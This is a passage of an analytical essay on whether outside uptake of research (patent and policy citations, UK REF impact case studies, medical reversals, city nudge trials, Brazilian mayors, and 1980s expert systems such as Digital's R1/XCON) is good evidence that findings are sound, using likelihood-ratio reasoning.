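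Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% were connected to a later patent by a chain of citations, a higher share than Jones had expected. Similarly, 61% of patents were connected back to a paper. These chains were typically two to four citations long. Patents that cited a paper directly were usually filed about six years after it was published, and indirect links typically formed within 20 years. Mathematics papers were the least likely to be cited directly by a patent, but many were linked to one indirectly.

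The figure is less impressive than it looks, because chains of citations multiply quickly. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2018) reports that patents directly cited only 4.4% of the papers in Ahmadpoor and Jones's data. But a paper with ten citations, each from a paper that itself has ten, has 110 papers downstream. If each of those had an independent 4.4% chance of being cited by a patent, the chance that at least one was cited would be 1 − 0.956¹¹⁰, or about 99%. Real citations cluster within topics, so the true chance is lower, but a paper with a reasonable number of citations, sound or not, will usually be connected to a patent. Papers that fail to replicate may even be better connected, since the ones that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied had more citations than those that replicated.

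Direct links are more informative. Papers that a patent cited directly were four times more likely than others to be among the most-cited papers in their field. Patents that cited papers directly were 52% more likely to become highly cited, and their owners were more likely to pay to renew them. Jones concluded that useful and scientifically important work overlap a good deal, as in Louis Pasteur's research on spoiled food, which led him to the germ theory of disease.

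### Why the two lists of favourites differ

Ke's study of biomedical research seems to support the opposite conclusion. He matched US patents from 1976 to 2013 with papers in MEDLINE, a medical database, and found 919,222 papers with at least one patent citation, about 4% of the total. Among these, papers cited more by other papers tended to be cited more by patents, but the rank correlation was only 0.228 (1 would mean identical rankings). Of the 1% of papers that patents cited most, only 18% were also in the top 1% for citations from other papers.

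The paper that introduced BLAST, a program for comparing genetic sequences, is the only one in the top ten of both the list of papers most cited by other papers and the list of those most cited by patents. The rest of the first list is mostly papers on laboratory methods. At the top is a 1951 paper on measuring protein, with more than 275,000 citations from papers and 247 from patents. The second list includes a 1988 paper about mutations in a growth factor, with 1,938 citations from patents and 44 from papers.

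The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Ahmadpoor and Jones compared papers that patents cite with papers that they don't. Ke looked mostly within the first group, and tested whether the papers cited most by patents were also the ones cited most by other papers. The 18% overlap is small in absolute terms, but it would be about 1% if the two kinds of citation were unrelated. Even with a fourfold advantage, most papers that patents cite may not be highly cited by other papers. If 5% of ordinary papers become highly cited and 20% of patent-cited papers do, the other 80% of patent-cited papers don't.

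Patent citations carry information that scientists' citations lack, but it is less clear that this information is about quality. Four of the ten papers that patents cite most are about what happens to a protein when some of its amino acids change. Patent law is probably the reason. A company that has made one protein often wants to claim similar ones, and an examiner can cite these papers to argue that even a small change may stop the protein from working. If so, hundreds of patents cite these papers even though the patents' inventors never used them.

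Citations from patents also come later than citations from other papers. In Ke's data, the typical paper's citations from scientists peaked 4 years after publication, and its citations from patents peaked after 8. Within five years, almost every paper had been cited by another paper, but only 30% had been cited in a patent. Anyone using patents to judge a young field will therefore have to wait.

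### What a citation in a patent shows

Scientists mostly cite papers to explain what they are building on. Patent citations serve mainly to settle how much the inventor can claim as new. US law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work they know about, and examiners can add more. A citation therefore shows that somebody considered a paper relevant to the legal claim, but not that the inventor read it, that the invention depends on it, or that anybody ever made or sold the invention. Examiners also do not repeat a paper's experiments before citing it.

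*Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, a draft by Arts and Melluso that draws on research up to 2025, collects surveys in which inventors said what had helped them. Between 50% and 70% of the papers cited in the patents had not been important to the invention. Conversely, between 30% and 65% of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on scientific research cited no papers.

Academic citations are not much better than patent citations as a measure of influence. Arts and Melluso mention a survey of 9,000 academics who said that more than half of the papers they cited had influenced them only slightly. Both counts are noisy, but for different reasons, so errors in one won't always appear in the other.

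Researchers can look at the papers cited in a patent's text, where inventors describe how the invention works, instead of the official list on the front page. *In-Text Patent Citations* (Bryan, Ozcan and Sampat, 2019) found that only 24% of the papers cited on front pages also appear in the text, and 31% of those cited in the text also appear on the front page, so a researcher who uses only one source will miss most of the papers in the other.

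Instead of counting citations, Arts and Melluso searched 7.7 million US patents for phrases that had first appeared in scientific papers, such as "monoclonal antibody". Only 22% of the patents cite a paper, but 96% contain at least one such phrase. They checked the method against a survey of industrial laboratories. Laboratories whose managers reported relying more on public research had patents with more of these phrases, even among laboratories whose patents cited no papers.

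The phrases were also much older than the cited papers, averaging 46 years when the inventor applied for the patent, compared with 10 years for the papers. Inventors stop citing the source of an idea once everybody knows it, so citation counts may miss a field's most complete successes.

The 96% figure, in turn, overstates how much industry uses science. An inventor who writes "polypropylene" may be thinking of a plastic bottle rather than polymer chemistry. The direction of influence is also uncertain. Of the phrases that occur in both papers and patents, 43% appeared in a patent first, so some of the overlap comes from scientists drawing on industry's work. For example, a company described interleukin-7, a protein of the immune system, in a 1988 patent application, and 997 later papers used the term.

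### Policy documents

Governments also cite research, but estimates of how often vary widely. *How many scientific papers are mentioned in policy-related documents?* (Haunschild and Bornmann, 2016) found that policy documents mentioned 0.32% of 11.3 million papers from 2000 to 2014. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) found a share about twelve times as high, 3.9% of 18.3 million papers from 2010 to 2019.

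The twelvefold difference comes from the databases' coverage, not from a sudden rise in officials' interest in science. Haunschild and Bornmann used data from Altmetric, which then tracked a little over 100 sources, most of them international bodies or publishers of documents in English. Fang and colleagues used Overton, which had more than a thousand sources. Haunschild and Bornmann advised against using mentions in policy documents to measure impact until the databases covered more.

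Overton has grown since then, but the share of its documents that cite research has fallen. In June 2020 it held 2.73 million documents, of which about 14.5% cited research. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined the 17.5 million documents it held in June 2025 and found that only 7.7% did. The rate also varies with the country, language and type of source. An official who writes in a language that Overton covers poorly may rely on research as much as anyone without that use appearing in the data.

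Citation rates differ just as much between fields. Fang and colleagues found that policy documents cited 12.3% of papers in the social sciences and humanities, 5.7% in biomedicine, 0.9% in mathematics and computer science and 0.6% in the physical sciences and engineering. Ministries have more occasion to cite a paper about schools than one about semiconductors, so these rates don't measure the relative progress of fields. Older papers have also had more time to be cited. Policy documents had cited 6.5% of the papers from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019.

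Even a perfect count of policy citations might add little to what scholarly citations already show. Dorta-González (2025), in *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking*, studied nearly 150,000 articles from political science and policy journals. Citations from other scholars had the strongest positive association with citations in policy documents of any factor tested. News and blog mentions were also associated with more policy citations, while mentions on X were associated with slightly fewer.

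Dorta-González suggests that policymakers see highly cited papers as more trustworthy. If so, they are partly copying academics, and an observer who adds policy citations to academic ones counts some of the same opinions twice. The two kinds of citation could also be associated because good or important papers attract both audiences separately. One would have to compare how often officials cite findings that replicated and findings that didn't. None of these studies of economics, patents or policy makes that comparison, so they don't provide the likelihood ratio needed to treat an outside citation as evidence that a finding is sound.

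### When uptake becomes a target

Researchers in Britain have a special reason to care whether outsiders cite their work. The four public bodies that fund universities there run a national assessment, the Research Excellence Framework (REF), and use it to distribute about £2 billion a year. Since 2014, part of each university's score has depended on impact, which REF 2021's *What is REF impact?* defines as an effect, change or benefit beyond academia, for example in the economy, public policy or health.

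Impact counted for 20% of the REF score in 2014 and 25% in 2021, according to Times Higher Education's *REF 2021* (2022). REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025) sets impact at 25% again, with research outputs at 55% and the research environment at 20%. Universities must submit their evidence by November 2028, and the results will come out in December 2029.

Universities present evidence of their impact in case studies. *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024) describes the form, which allows a 100-word summary, 500 words on the research, six references, 750 words on its effects outside the university, and up to ten supporting sources, such as testimonials or policy documents. A panel of experts then grades each case study.

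A case study is much richer evidence than a citation count because it can describe an actual change in practice and has to explain how the research contributed to it.

Universities submitted 6,781 case studies in 2021, but that number isn't evidence of progress, because the rules set how many each department had to provide according to its number of staff, with a minimum of two. Universities naturally chose their best cases, so a department with two excellent ones looks the same whether it had forty failures or none. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026), which analyses the case studies, cautions that they cover only the impact that universities chose to submit and don't identify everyone who helped to bring it about.

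The grades don't separate departments very well either. The average for impact was 3.24 out of 4 in 2014 and 3.35 in 2021, higher than the average for research outputs both times. Universities may have learned to write better case studies, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the scores for outputs rose even more, from 2.90 to 3.16.

If impact determines a quarter of the £2 billion, an average case study is worth about £74,000 a year (£500 million divided by 6,781), and a top-graded one is worth more. That gives universities good reason to hire people to promote their research to ministries and companies, and to collect testimonials from them afterwards. Funders want some of this promotion because useful research often goes unused, but it also works for unsound research.

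Promotion can increase uptake while making it weaker evidence that a result is sound. In the earlier example, outsiders adopted 30% of sound results and 10% of unsound ones. If promotion raises both rates by 20 percentage points, to 50% and 30%, outsiders use more sound research, which may well be worth the money. But the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7, and the chance that an adopted result is sound falls from 75% to about 63%.

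The impact rules may also change what researchers study. Some chemists, physicists and mathematicians feared being pushed towards work with a quick economic benefit. Case studies for 2029 can draw on research from as early as 2008, which allows about twenty years for slow work to be put to use. That is long enough for most of the links that Ahmadpoor and Jones found between papers and patents, but not for a subject like group theory, which had no practical use for about a century.

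Credit is also hard to assign. Wonkhe, a website about British higher education, reports that 72% of the 2021 case studies drew on two or more disciplines. A university needs to show that its research contributed to a change, which is easier than showing that the change would not have happened without it. Several universities can each describe a real contribution to the same reform, so adding up their claims would count the reform several times.

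Earlier rounds of the REF accepted a case study only if the research behind it was of at least two-star quality on a four-star scale. REF 2029 has dropped that requirement to save universities work and let them submit a wider range of impacts. Panels will still grade research outputs separately, but a university can now earn credit for the influence of research below two stars.

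## Whether doctors and city governments adopt what works

Counts of outside citations don't show how much more often people use sound research than unsound research. Medicine and city government provide more direct evidence. Researchers have tested particular treatments and official letters in randomized trials, and others have recorded which of them doctors and officials use. These trials assign people to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so if one group does much better, the treatment is probably the reason.

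Doctors had often adopted a practice before anyone tested it in a trial, whereas the city officials already had trial results when they decided whether to adopt a practice.

### Treatments that trials overturned

A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or than doing less. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) found 396 reversals in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They screened 7,036 articles, from *JAMA* and *The Lancet* between 2003 and 2017 and from the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2011 and 2017, and kept the 3,017 that reported a randomized trial of a medical practice.

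Two reviewers judged each trial separately. They set aside 1,373 trials of novel practices, which doctors used only in clinical trials. A practice counted as established if guidelines recommended it or the reviewers could prove that doctors used it outside trials. Of the 1,644 trials of established practices, 1,229 had positive or inconclusive results. In the other 415, the practice failed, typically because it did not improve the trial's main outcome significantly more than an older or lesser treatment did.

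The team then looked for systematic reviews, which combine the results of many trials on the same question, and dropped 19 practices that these reviews supported. That left the 396 reversals. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of them (53%) and were inconclusive about another 109. The team found no review for the remaining 78.

Rapid uptake of a treatment can be a misleading sign of progress. American doctors' use of steroid injections in the spine grew by 271% between 1994 and 2001, and the total cost rose from $24 million to more than $175 million. But a 2014 trial in patients with a narrowed spinal canal found that after six weeks, injections of a steroid with an anaesthetic did not relieve pain significantly better than the anaesthetic alone.

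### Why doctors could not see that stockings failed

Compression stockings for stroke patients were a reasonable practice that turned out not to work. A patient who cannot walk after a stroke may develop a clot in the deep veins of the leg, which can break loose and block an artery in the lungs. Tight stockings squeeze the leg and help keep the blood moving. In the late nineteenth century, German doctors noticed that clots near the skin disappeared under compression bandages. Doctors were using compression stockings by the 1930s, and many more adopted them after a trial in 2000. National stroke guidelines recommended them despite little evidence from trials on people who had just had a stroke.

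A 2009 trial studied about 2,500 such patients, half of whom wore thigh-length stockings. Clots formed in 126 of the patients with stockings (10%) and 133 of those without (10.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Problems such as blisters and broken skin affected 5% of the patients with stockings and 1% of the others.

A doctor on a stroke ward had little chance of discovering whether stockings prevented clots. Nine out of ten patients had no clot with or without stockings, so the stockings appeared to work. Suppose a doctor treated 60 stroke patients a year. About six would develop clots without effective stockings, and about four would if stockings prevented a third of clots. The number varies by more than that by chance from year to year. Many clots also cause no symptoms, so a doctor would not find them without a scan.

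Doctors' use of the stockings was therefore almost no evidence that they worked. Doctors could find out only because somebody paid for a large trial. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for one if their product already sells. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that industry alone funded 9% of the trials behind the reversals and that 64% had no industry funding. By comparison, industry funded between 35% and 49% of the trials on the main American register from 2006 to 2014.

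Doctors are often slow to give up a practice, even after a trial shows that it doesn't work. A regulator can sometimes get them to stop sooner. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration approved bevacizumab, a drug that cost $88,000 a year per patient, for advanced breast cancer on early evidence. It withdrew that approval in 2011 because patients who took the drug did not live longer. Most operations and ward routines don't need a regulator's approval, so there is often none to withdraw.

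### What share of medical practice fails

The 396 reversals make up 13% of the 3,017 trials and 24% of the trials of established practices. The 13% is not the share of medical practice that fails, because the total includes trials of novel treatments, which could not have been reversals whatever they found.

An earlier review by some of the same researchers, *A decade of reversal* (2013), reported a higher figure. Prasad and colleagues examined every original article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010, including studies that were not randomized trials. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it and the rest were inconclusive. Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013), a news item for hospital managers, turned this into a claim that about 40% of current medical practices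 may be ineffective.

That claim would follow only if researchers tested practices at random. They tend to run expensive trials of practices they already doubt, and they don't test ones that obviously work, such as setting broken legs. Editors also choose what to print, and new treatments that succeed and old ones that fail are probably both easier to publish in a leading journal. This would explain why treatments that doctors had not yet adopted appeared to succeed twice as often as treatments that they had. In the same ten years of the journal, 756 of the 981 articles on new practices (77%) found that the new practice beat standard care.

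Errors also occur in the other direction, because doctors may never test a practice they all trust. *The reversal of cardiology practices* reports that only 11% of the guidelines from two leading American heart organizations rest on the highest grade of evidence, while 48% rest on the lowest.

Some of the reversals may also be mistaken. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted yearly mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal, because a trial of 160,921 women found no statistically significant fall in deaths from breast cancer. But the trial's best estimate was a 17% fall, and its results were compatible with anything from a 34% fall to a 4% rise. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors, went back to recommending regular mammograms from the age of 40.

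Nobody knows what share of established medical practice fails, but the number of reversals is still sobering, because long training, a duty to patients and the threat of lawsuits all give doctors reason to be careful. Most other people who adopt research have fewer reasons to check it.

### Findings that never reached patients

An observer who relies on uptake will also overlook good research, since few laboratory discoveries become treatments. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, followed 101 articles that six leading basic science journals had published between 1979 and 1983. Each article clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002:

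- 27 of the 101 had led to a published randomized trial
- 19 had led to at least one trial with a favourable result
- 5 had led to a treatment licensed for use
- 1 had led to a treatment that doctors used widely

Most of the findings that dropped out did so early, and 74 never led to a published randomized trial. A finding that had not led to a human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later. Findings reached human trials about eight times faster if an author worked in industry. Companies may have picked the better findings, or they may have had the money and staff to run trials.

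For basic discoveries that lead to highly cited studies in humans, the median time to the first such study is 24 years, according to *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*.

Of the 101 findings, 96 did not go forward, but many of those were probably false, true only in animals, or too dangerous to use. The count therefore doesn't mean that medicine wasted 96 good ideas. A more relevant question is whether the findings that went forward were better than the ones that didn't.

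Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes a survey of 1,026 stroke treatments that scientists had tried on animals. The treatments that went on to human tests had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that went no further, so reaching human tests was not a sign that a treatment had done better in animals. Ioannidis took this to mean that researchers were not choosing rationally. That may be too harsh, because they may have preferred drugs that were safer or easier to give quickly.

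Ioannidis also suggested that some discoveries are lost because specialists in different fields don't communicate. In 2005, papers cited the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* 404,397 times, more than any other scientific journal. Only nine of those citations came from *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, the leading journal on new infections.

### When a company tried to use the results

A drug company may spend years and a great deal of money on a drug, so it has good reason to check the underlying science first. Begley and Ellis (2012), in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, reported that over about a decade, scientists at Amgen, an American biotechnology company, tried to confirm the findings of 53 "landmark" papers before pursuing related work of their own. They succeeded with 6 (11%).

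Amgen's scientists deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, such as a fresh way to attack tumours, and they expected some of them to fail. A skilled laboratory can also fail to repeat a correct experiment. The 89% figure therefore doesn't mean that 89% of cancer research is wrong. Amgen did not publish a list of the 53 papers, so other scientists could not check its conclusions.

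Glenn Begley was not a disinterested witness, since he had run Amgen's cancer research and disclosed in *How to Identify the Papers Where the Data Just Won't Stand Up* (Begley, 2014) that he still held stock in the company. But it is hard to see how Amgen gained from the failures, because 53 solid findings would have given it 53 starting points for new drugs.

An attempt to use a result can be much better evidence that the result is sound than a decision to adopt a practice. The doctors who prescribed stockings had no comparison group, whereas Amgen's scientists were looking for a specific result and could see when it did not appear. Suppose a sound finding passes such a check 80% of the time and an unsound one 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for passing is 16, so a pass would raise the probability that a finding is sound from 50% to about 94%.

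To judge progress by uptake, an observer has to know whether the research held up when others tried to use it. Amgen's scientists tried to confirm the findings of 53 cancer papers and succeeded with 6, so someone who counted only the papers they took up would have credited cancer research with 53 successes.

### Letters from 30 American cities

City governments send residents many letters and emails, so they can cheaply test whether a small change in wording works. Behavioural scientists call this kind of change a nudge. The North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies behavioural science to public services, helped cities run such tests. In one, a city sent people with overdue traffic fines either its usual letter or a simpler version, and compared how many in each group paid within three months.

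In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 of these randomized trials, run in 30 US cities between 2015 and 2019. Over a year starting in March 2021, they asked the city departments whether they had used any of the tested nudges since the trial. They got an answer for all 73, so their record includes the failures that universities can leave out of their impact case studies.

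The cities adopted only 20 of the 73 nudges (27%), although conditions favored adoption. The nudges were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and legal and political objections had mostly been dealt with before the trial began. The evidence came from each city's own residents, and the team explained it in a short report without jargon.

Before releasing the results, DellaVigna and colleagues asked 118 people, mostly academic researchers and staff of nudge units, to predict them. The average forecast for overall adoption was 32%, which was close to the actual rate. The forecasters were much less accurate about which nudges the cities would adopt.

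| Type of trial | Nudges adopted | Adoption rate | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 4 of 16 | 25% | 11% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 | 25% | 23% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 of 33 | 30% | 47% |
| New communication | 6 of 52 | 12% | 30% |
| Change to an existing communication | 14 of 21 | 67% | 41% |

Cities adopted nudges that had clearly worked barely more often than nudges that had done nothing or backfired. Effect size may have mattered a little more, since cities adopted 17% of the nudges in the third of trials with the smallest effects and 38% in the third with the largest. Each third had only about 24 trials, so that difference could be due to chance.

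It mattered far more whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. The gap in adoption between existing and new communications was 55 percentage points, five times what the forecasters expected. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. A city that already sends a yearly tax letter only has to change the wording, while a city that sent a reminder for the first time as part of the trial has to find the staff and time to keep sending it. In all 46 cases where a city did not adopt a new communication, it sent nothing afterwards. Cities dropped two new messages even though each had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points.

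Other explanations fit less well. The gap was about as large for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send, as for letters and postcards. It also remained when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city, so it doesn't just come from differences between well-run and badly run cities. City staff hadn't forgotten what the trials found, either. They recalled the results in 15 cases and were right in 14 of them.

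Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, offered what he called a cynical explanation, that cities run trials because working with a nudge unit is fashionable and lets them say they are doing science. This may help explain why they started so many new messages and then dropped them. But officials seemed to respond to evidence when it was easy to act on. Among nudges in existing communications, they adopted 9 of the 10 that had clearly worked and 5 of the 11 that had not. Cities that tested several versions and adopted one chose the most effective version in five of six cases.

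### How much a city's adoption reveals

The city data make it possible to calculate a likelihood ratio from real decisions instead of invented percentages. Count a nudge as sound if its trial found a positive and statistically significant effect. Cities adopted 10 of the 33 sound nudges and 10 of the 40 others, so

likelihood ratio = (10/33) / (10/40) = 0.303 / 0.25 ≈ 1.2

If a nudge has an even chance of working, learning that a city adopted it raises that chance only to about 55%, as in the earlier invented example with the same ratio. The raw percentages are also close: 50% of the 20 nudges that cities adopted had clearly worked, compared with 45% of all 73.

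Learning that a city did not adopt a nudge is even less informative. Cities did not adopt 23 of the 33 sound nudges (70%) and 30 of the 40 others (75%). The ratio of these rates is 0.93, which lowers a 50% chance that a nudge is sound only to about 48%.

These estimates are rough because the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the first ratio runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, which would put the observer's final probability between 37% and 72%. The experts' forecasts imply a ratio of about 2.6, at the top of that range. Adoption could still be moderately informative, but the data make it unlikely to be strong evidence.

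The average also hides a large difference between the two kinds of communication.

| Communication | Clearly worked, adopted | Others, adopted | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 | 2.0 | 66% |
| New | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 | 0.25 | 20% |

The second row is probably a fluke, since it rests on only six adoptions. Taken literally, it means that a city's adoption of a new message should make an observer more doubtful that the message works. The first row is more plausible, because officials who had to send a letter anyway had little reason not to choose the better one. If so, adoption is a better sign that something works when the adopter can easily act on the evidence.

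Statistical significance is an imperfect measure of whether a nudge works. Some of the 40 other nudges probably helped a little, in trials too small to show it, and grouping them with the real failures pulls the ratio towards 1. Officials may also have had good reasons to keep a letter that did not raise payments, such as it being easier to read. The stakes in city mail were low, and the ratio may not hold for hospitals or bridge builders.

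Cities left many effective nudges unused. Assuming the effects lasted, the nudges that cities adopted improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 0.89 percentage points across all 73 trials. Adopting every nudge with a positive effect would have raised that average to 2.70 points.

### The Brazilian mayors

Evidence sometimes changes what governments do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor described several randomized trials in which such letters had raised tax payments, showed the mayors a template and gave them a printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

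Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later and reached someone in 81% of them. In towns whose mayors had not been invited, 32% of the officials interviewed said the town sent tax reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimated that attending the session raised the chance that a town sent them by 10 percentage points. The standard error was about 5 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 20 points.

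The session also seems to have changed what officials believed. Mayors who attended, and tax staff in their towns, gave more accurate estimates of how much the letters raise tax payments. Hjort and colleagues acknowledged that the mayors might have responded just as well to a recommendation with no research behind it, or to learning that such letters exist.

The bigger limitation for judging uptake is that all the mayors who attended heard about a policy that works. To find out whether mayors adopt good policies more often than bad ones, researchers would also have to present an ineffective policy to some mayors, just as persuasively, and see how many adopted it.

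In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, to predict the effect of a programme for young children, and then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average the officials changed their predictions substantially, although about a quarter did not change them at all. They trusted large studies more than small ones, but the difference was less than it should have been statistically. A study from Colombia had nearly 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, so under standard assumptions the officials should have given it 11 times the weight relative to their earlier beliefs, but they gave it 1.8 times the weight.

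Who had the evidence helps reconcile the Brazilian and American results. The American cities already had it but often lacked anyone with the authority and time to act on it. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked 62 city employees what would help them keep sending a successful message, the employees put support from senior decision-makers first and stronger evidence last. In Brazil, the researchers took their evidence directly to the mayors, who could order the letters themselves.

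## Expert systems in 1980s industry

In January 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, began using an expert system called R1 to work out how to assemble the computers its customers had ordered. An expert system is a program that does a specialist's job by following rules that people have written for it. The company's staff could check R1's answers, whereas doctors often couldn't tell whether a treatment worked. The company could also act on what it knew, which city officials were often unable to do.

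R1 did the job well, and many other companies went on to build expert systems. This commercial success was very little evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers were making progress on their central problem of building machines with general intelligence, though some people took it as a sign that they were.

### How the rules work

An expert system of this kind has three parts, as Hillyer (1985) explains in *A Knowledge-Based Expert Systems Primer and Catalog*: a set of if-then rules, a set of facts, and a mechanism that applies the rules to the facts to deduce new ones. Suppose that a program for checking computer orders has these rules:

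1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.
3. If a cabinet has no power supply, add a power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive for a computer whose only cabinet is full. At first only rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. The controller needs a slot, so rule 2 now applies and the program adds a cabinet. That triggers rule 3, and the program adds a power supply. Then no rule applies and it stops. The program has added the power supply this customer needs, even though no single rule connects disk drives with power supplies.

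The program checks only what its rules cover. If no rule covers voltage, an order from a customer in a country with a different mains voltage will still go through.

### R1 at Digital

Digital let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. *R1* (John McDermott, 1980) describes a program built to decide what changes an order needed for the computer to work, and then draw diagrams of how the parts fitted together. Digital had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for this.

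McDermott, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, described the project in *The Formative Years*. The first version took about three months of one person's time and had 250 rules, enough for simple orders. He then showed R1's output to Digital's experts, asked them what was wrong with it, and wrote new rules to fix each mistake. By September 1979, R1 had about 750 rules. He was surprised that the special cases took twice as many rules as the basic task.

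Digital tested R1 thoroughly before relying on it. Six experts checked its work on the 50 most recent orders, spending eight hours on the first, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of these concerned details that the company's human configurers didn't work out.

The test of fifty orders was still too small, because it covered only a small part of the variety that customers would ask for. People at Digital expected R1 to get 90% of orders right soon afterwards, but from May to December 1980 the staff who supervised it filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes divided fairly evenly into five groups: wrong data about components, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in entering the order, and false alarms. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly 16% of orders (two fifths of 40%).

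The program improved as Digital's staff worked through the reports. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, and people estimated that it saved Digital $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. The savings figure is the least certain, because it depends on what Digital would have spent without R1. But Digital had watched the program closely for six years and could have gone back to human configurers, so its continued use is good evidence that R1 was worth having.

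### The cost of keeping it right

Digital renamed the program XCON, and it kept growing. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) described the experience from inside the company, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) examined the program's state after seven years.

| Date | Number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
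| Mid-1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

About half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or around 60 a week. Soloway and colleagues reported that the program still performed satisfactorily but was increasingly hard to change. Digital had developed a new programming language, RIME, largely to make the program's successor easier to maintain.

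Some of this cost came from the task itself. Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of the product knowledge in R1 changed each year, and any program that configured those products would have needed updating. The rules also added to the cost. McDermott found that adding them piecemeal made the program convoluted. When he and his colleagues rewrote it in 1980, the new version did slightly more with only two thirds as many rules.

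Building R1 to the point where Digital could use it took less than a year of one person's work. By the end of 1980 Digital had a group of 12 people to maintain it, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital eventually set up a training programme for maintainers, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

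### Boom and bust

For several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use that other companies could use to judge the technology, according to Time's *Technology*. Many of the companies that invested early were therefore relying on the same case, so their decisions added little evidence beyond Digital's own use of XCON. Public money also drove the boom, which *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes as a government-funded bubble.

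Estimates of the industry's size differ widely. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) put the income of American companies selling tools for building expert systems at $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989, including consulting. These totals exclude computers and customers' spending on their own programmers. The newsletter's editors admitted that their method was "less than scientific", and a rival firm's estimates were about twice as high. Both sets of estimates were far below what investors had hoped for, and Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995) notes that the market turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller than the $4 billion once forecast.

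Vendors got into trouble while total sales were still growing, and several went out of business in 1987 and 1988. Those that had built their products around Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers, found very few buyers. Customers wanted expert systems that ran on the mainframes they already owned. In January 1990 the newsletter announced that "the AI winter is over" and predicted that 1991 and 1992 would be even better. In 1995, Gill reported that many vendors had failed or completely reorganized, and that major companies had cut back on expert systems or given them up.

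Even in good years, sales of expert system tools were a poor measure of how much the technology was used. VP-Expert, the most popular cheap tool, had sold about 60,000 copies by the end of 1989, but Cutter Information Corp. estimated that only several hundred larger expert systems and several thousand smaller ones were doing useful work in the country. Most buyers of cheap tools were schools and people who wanted to experiment.

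Gill checked what had happened to expert systems after they were adopted, which few people who count adoptions do. He chose an important subset of the systems in a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and asked about each one by telephone. By 1992 about a third were still thriving. Most of the rest had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by their owners.

Gill found that companies dropped the systems mainly because users didn't accept them, the developers left, nobody managed the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Most of the systems had not failed technically or lost money. American cities dropped effective letters for similar reasons, so a company's decision to drop an expert system is weak evidence that the system didn't work.

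However, technical and managerial failures are hard to tell apart. A program that needs specially trained staff to rewrite half its rules every year will be difficult to maintain when those staff leave. A manager may call that a staffing problem, but the problem would have been much smaller if the program could learn from its own mistakes. People who had championed a system may also have preferred to blame the organization.

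*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more positive picture. It found published records of 440 expert systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. But companies rarely publish articles about software they have stopped using, so a survey of publications will miss most of the failures that Gill could find by phone.

### Two claims about rules

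People correctly concluded from the spread of expert systems that hand-written rules were valuable for narrow tasks. They also concluded that such rules were a path to general intelligence. The vendor Inference Corporation advertised that artificial intelligence had come of age and that people could now program human knowledge and experience into a computer.

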